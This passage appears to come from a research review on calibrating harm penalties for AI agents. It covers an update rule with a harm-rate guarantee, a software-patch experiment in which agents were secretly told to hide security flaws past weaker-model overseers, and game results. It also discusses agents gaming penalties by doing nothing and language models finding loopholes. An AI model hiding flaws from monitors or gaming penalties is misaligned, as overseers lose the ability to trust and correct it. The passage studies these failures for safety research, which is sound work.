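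βₜ₊₁ = βₜ + η · (ℓₜ − α)

Here the loss ℓₜ is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η controls the size of each adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises the weight β by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so β stays level on average when one action in 20 is harmful.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T actions, the changes in β add up to η times the total loss minus η · α · T, so

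average loss = α + (β_T − β₀) / (η · T)

Once β passes some threshold β*, the penalty outweighs anything the agent could gain, and the system always chooses the default. The default is harmless by assumption, so β falls again and can never end up more than η above the threshold. The average loss is therefore at most

α + ((β* − β₀)/η + 1) / T

The second term shrinks towards zero as T grows. The result holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary has chosen.

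The guarantee becomes useful sooner when the overseers' scores differ more between a harmful action and the default. Suppose the harmful action is worth 1 point more to the agent than the default. If the overseers' scores for the two differ by 0.5 in total, a weight of 2 is enough to block it. Starting from β = 0 with η = 0.3, the second term is about 0.03 after 300 actions. If the action is so well disguised that the scores differ by only 0.01, the necessary weight is 100 and the second term is about 1.1 after the same number of actions. Since the loss can't exceed 1, the guarantee is then uninformative. If the scores don't differ at all, no weight will block the action.

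The main experiment used 300 real software issues. For each one, an agent wrote a thorough, a moderate and a minimal patch, and the minimal patch was the default. On about half of the issues, the researchers secretly instructed the agent to hide a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten calls to a weaker model served as overseers, each with access to only four random files from the project. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the calculated success rate of choosing randomly between the minimal and thorough patches, with the odds set so that the same share of flaws gets through.

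| Rule | Flawed patches accepted | Issues solved | Issues solved by the coin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The calibration worked, since the share of flawed patches stayed close to or below each target. But out of 300 issues, the system solved only about one to four more than the coin. The overseers therefore added little beyond what the controller could have achieved by limiting how often it accepted a thorough patch. One possible reason is that the penalty uses an absolute value, so it penalizes a patch the overseers think is better than the default as heavily as one they think is worse.

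The method looked more useful in text-based games with ethical choices. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, an agent without oversight committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned an average reward of 54. With a target of 10%, the rate was 10.9% and the average reward was 49, while an agent that always took the safest action earned 35. In *Pendragon Rising*, the same target reduced the violation rate from 30% to 8.2%, but the reward fell by about a quarter.

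One experiment compared the calibrated agent with a fixed-weight AUP agent in a small grid world. Each had to cross a field without harming animals, which were common in summer and scarce in winter. The fixed weight suited neither season. In one summer run, the fixed-weight agent did more harm than the calibrated agent, and in one winter run it stood still for up to 33 steps at a time. When both agents caused harm on about 22.5% of steps, the calibrated agent earned a reward of 70 and the fixed-weight agent earned 62.

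Calibration uses failures to set the weight β. The controller lowers β after every harmless action until something goes wrong. Armstrong and Levinstein warned against this because the first failure might be a catastrophe. Their objection is decisive for a system that could do irreparable damage, and the paper acknowledges that its method is poorly suited to very rare disasters. The method also limits only the rate of failures, so it permits more harm as the agent takes more actions. At a target rate of 5%, an agent that takes 10,000 actions can cause about 500 failures. For frequent mistakes that people can detect and repair, such as faulty code that a later check would catch, the method is a clear improvement on guessing a weight.

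### Whether a trained agent pursues its reward

The tactics for evading a penalty depend on an agent that searches for the highest-scoring plan. In 2022 Turner, who had developed AUP and found several of those tactics, cautioned that training does not necessarily produce such an agent. Reward strengthens whatever behaviour led to it, so the trained system may have habits and aims that earned reward without having reward as its goal, just as someone paid to practise the piano as a child may keep playing without caring about the money.

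If this is right, a loophole in the penalty is dangerous mainly when the agent encounters it during training. *RLVP* includes an experiment that shows how much such encounters matter. To write to a protected file, a model first had to read an access list and request permission. If it skipped either step, the computer reported success but wrote nothing. The model never read the list on its own, so the reward had nothing to strengthen, and every method that relied on reward alone ended with a success rate of zero. After the researchers added a single demonstration to the training, the model succeeded every time on new tasks. By the same reasoning, a penalty would not teach an agent to build one of Armstrong's helpers unless the agent had already tried something similar.

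However, agents find simple loopholes by accident. The model that stopped attempting proofs and the one that stopped making risky calls both learned to avoid penalties by doing nothing. Arguments about what an ideal optimiser would do correctly predicted these failures. Such arguments probably predict easy shortcuts better than plans with many stages, at least for systems that learn by trial and error.

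Some systems do search for the highest score, regardless of how training shaped them. The calibrated method above picks the best-scoring action from a list, so it favours harmful actions that the overseers fail to notice. This effect is small with three patches to choose from, but it would grow if the system compared thousands. A language model can also reason about a penalty described in its instructions, as the agents in the shared repository could, and might think of a loophole that never came up in training.

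Turner's caution also counts against relying on penalties. If reward doesn't become the agent's goal, low impact doesn't either, and an agent that avoided side effects in training may have learned only a narrower habit. Kovalenko and Redchych trained their models on examples instead of rewards, but their results show how narrow such a habit can be. The fine-tuned models almost never skipped a confirmation in the office tasks, but in the shop each paid without asking in at least 13 of the 28 purchase tasks.
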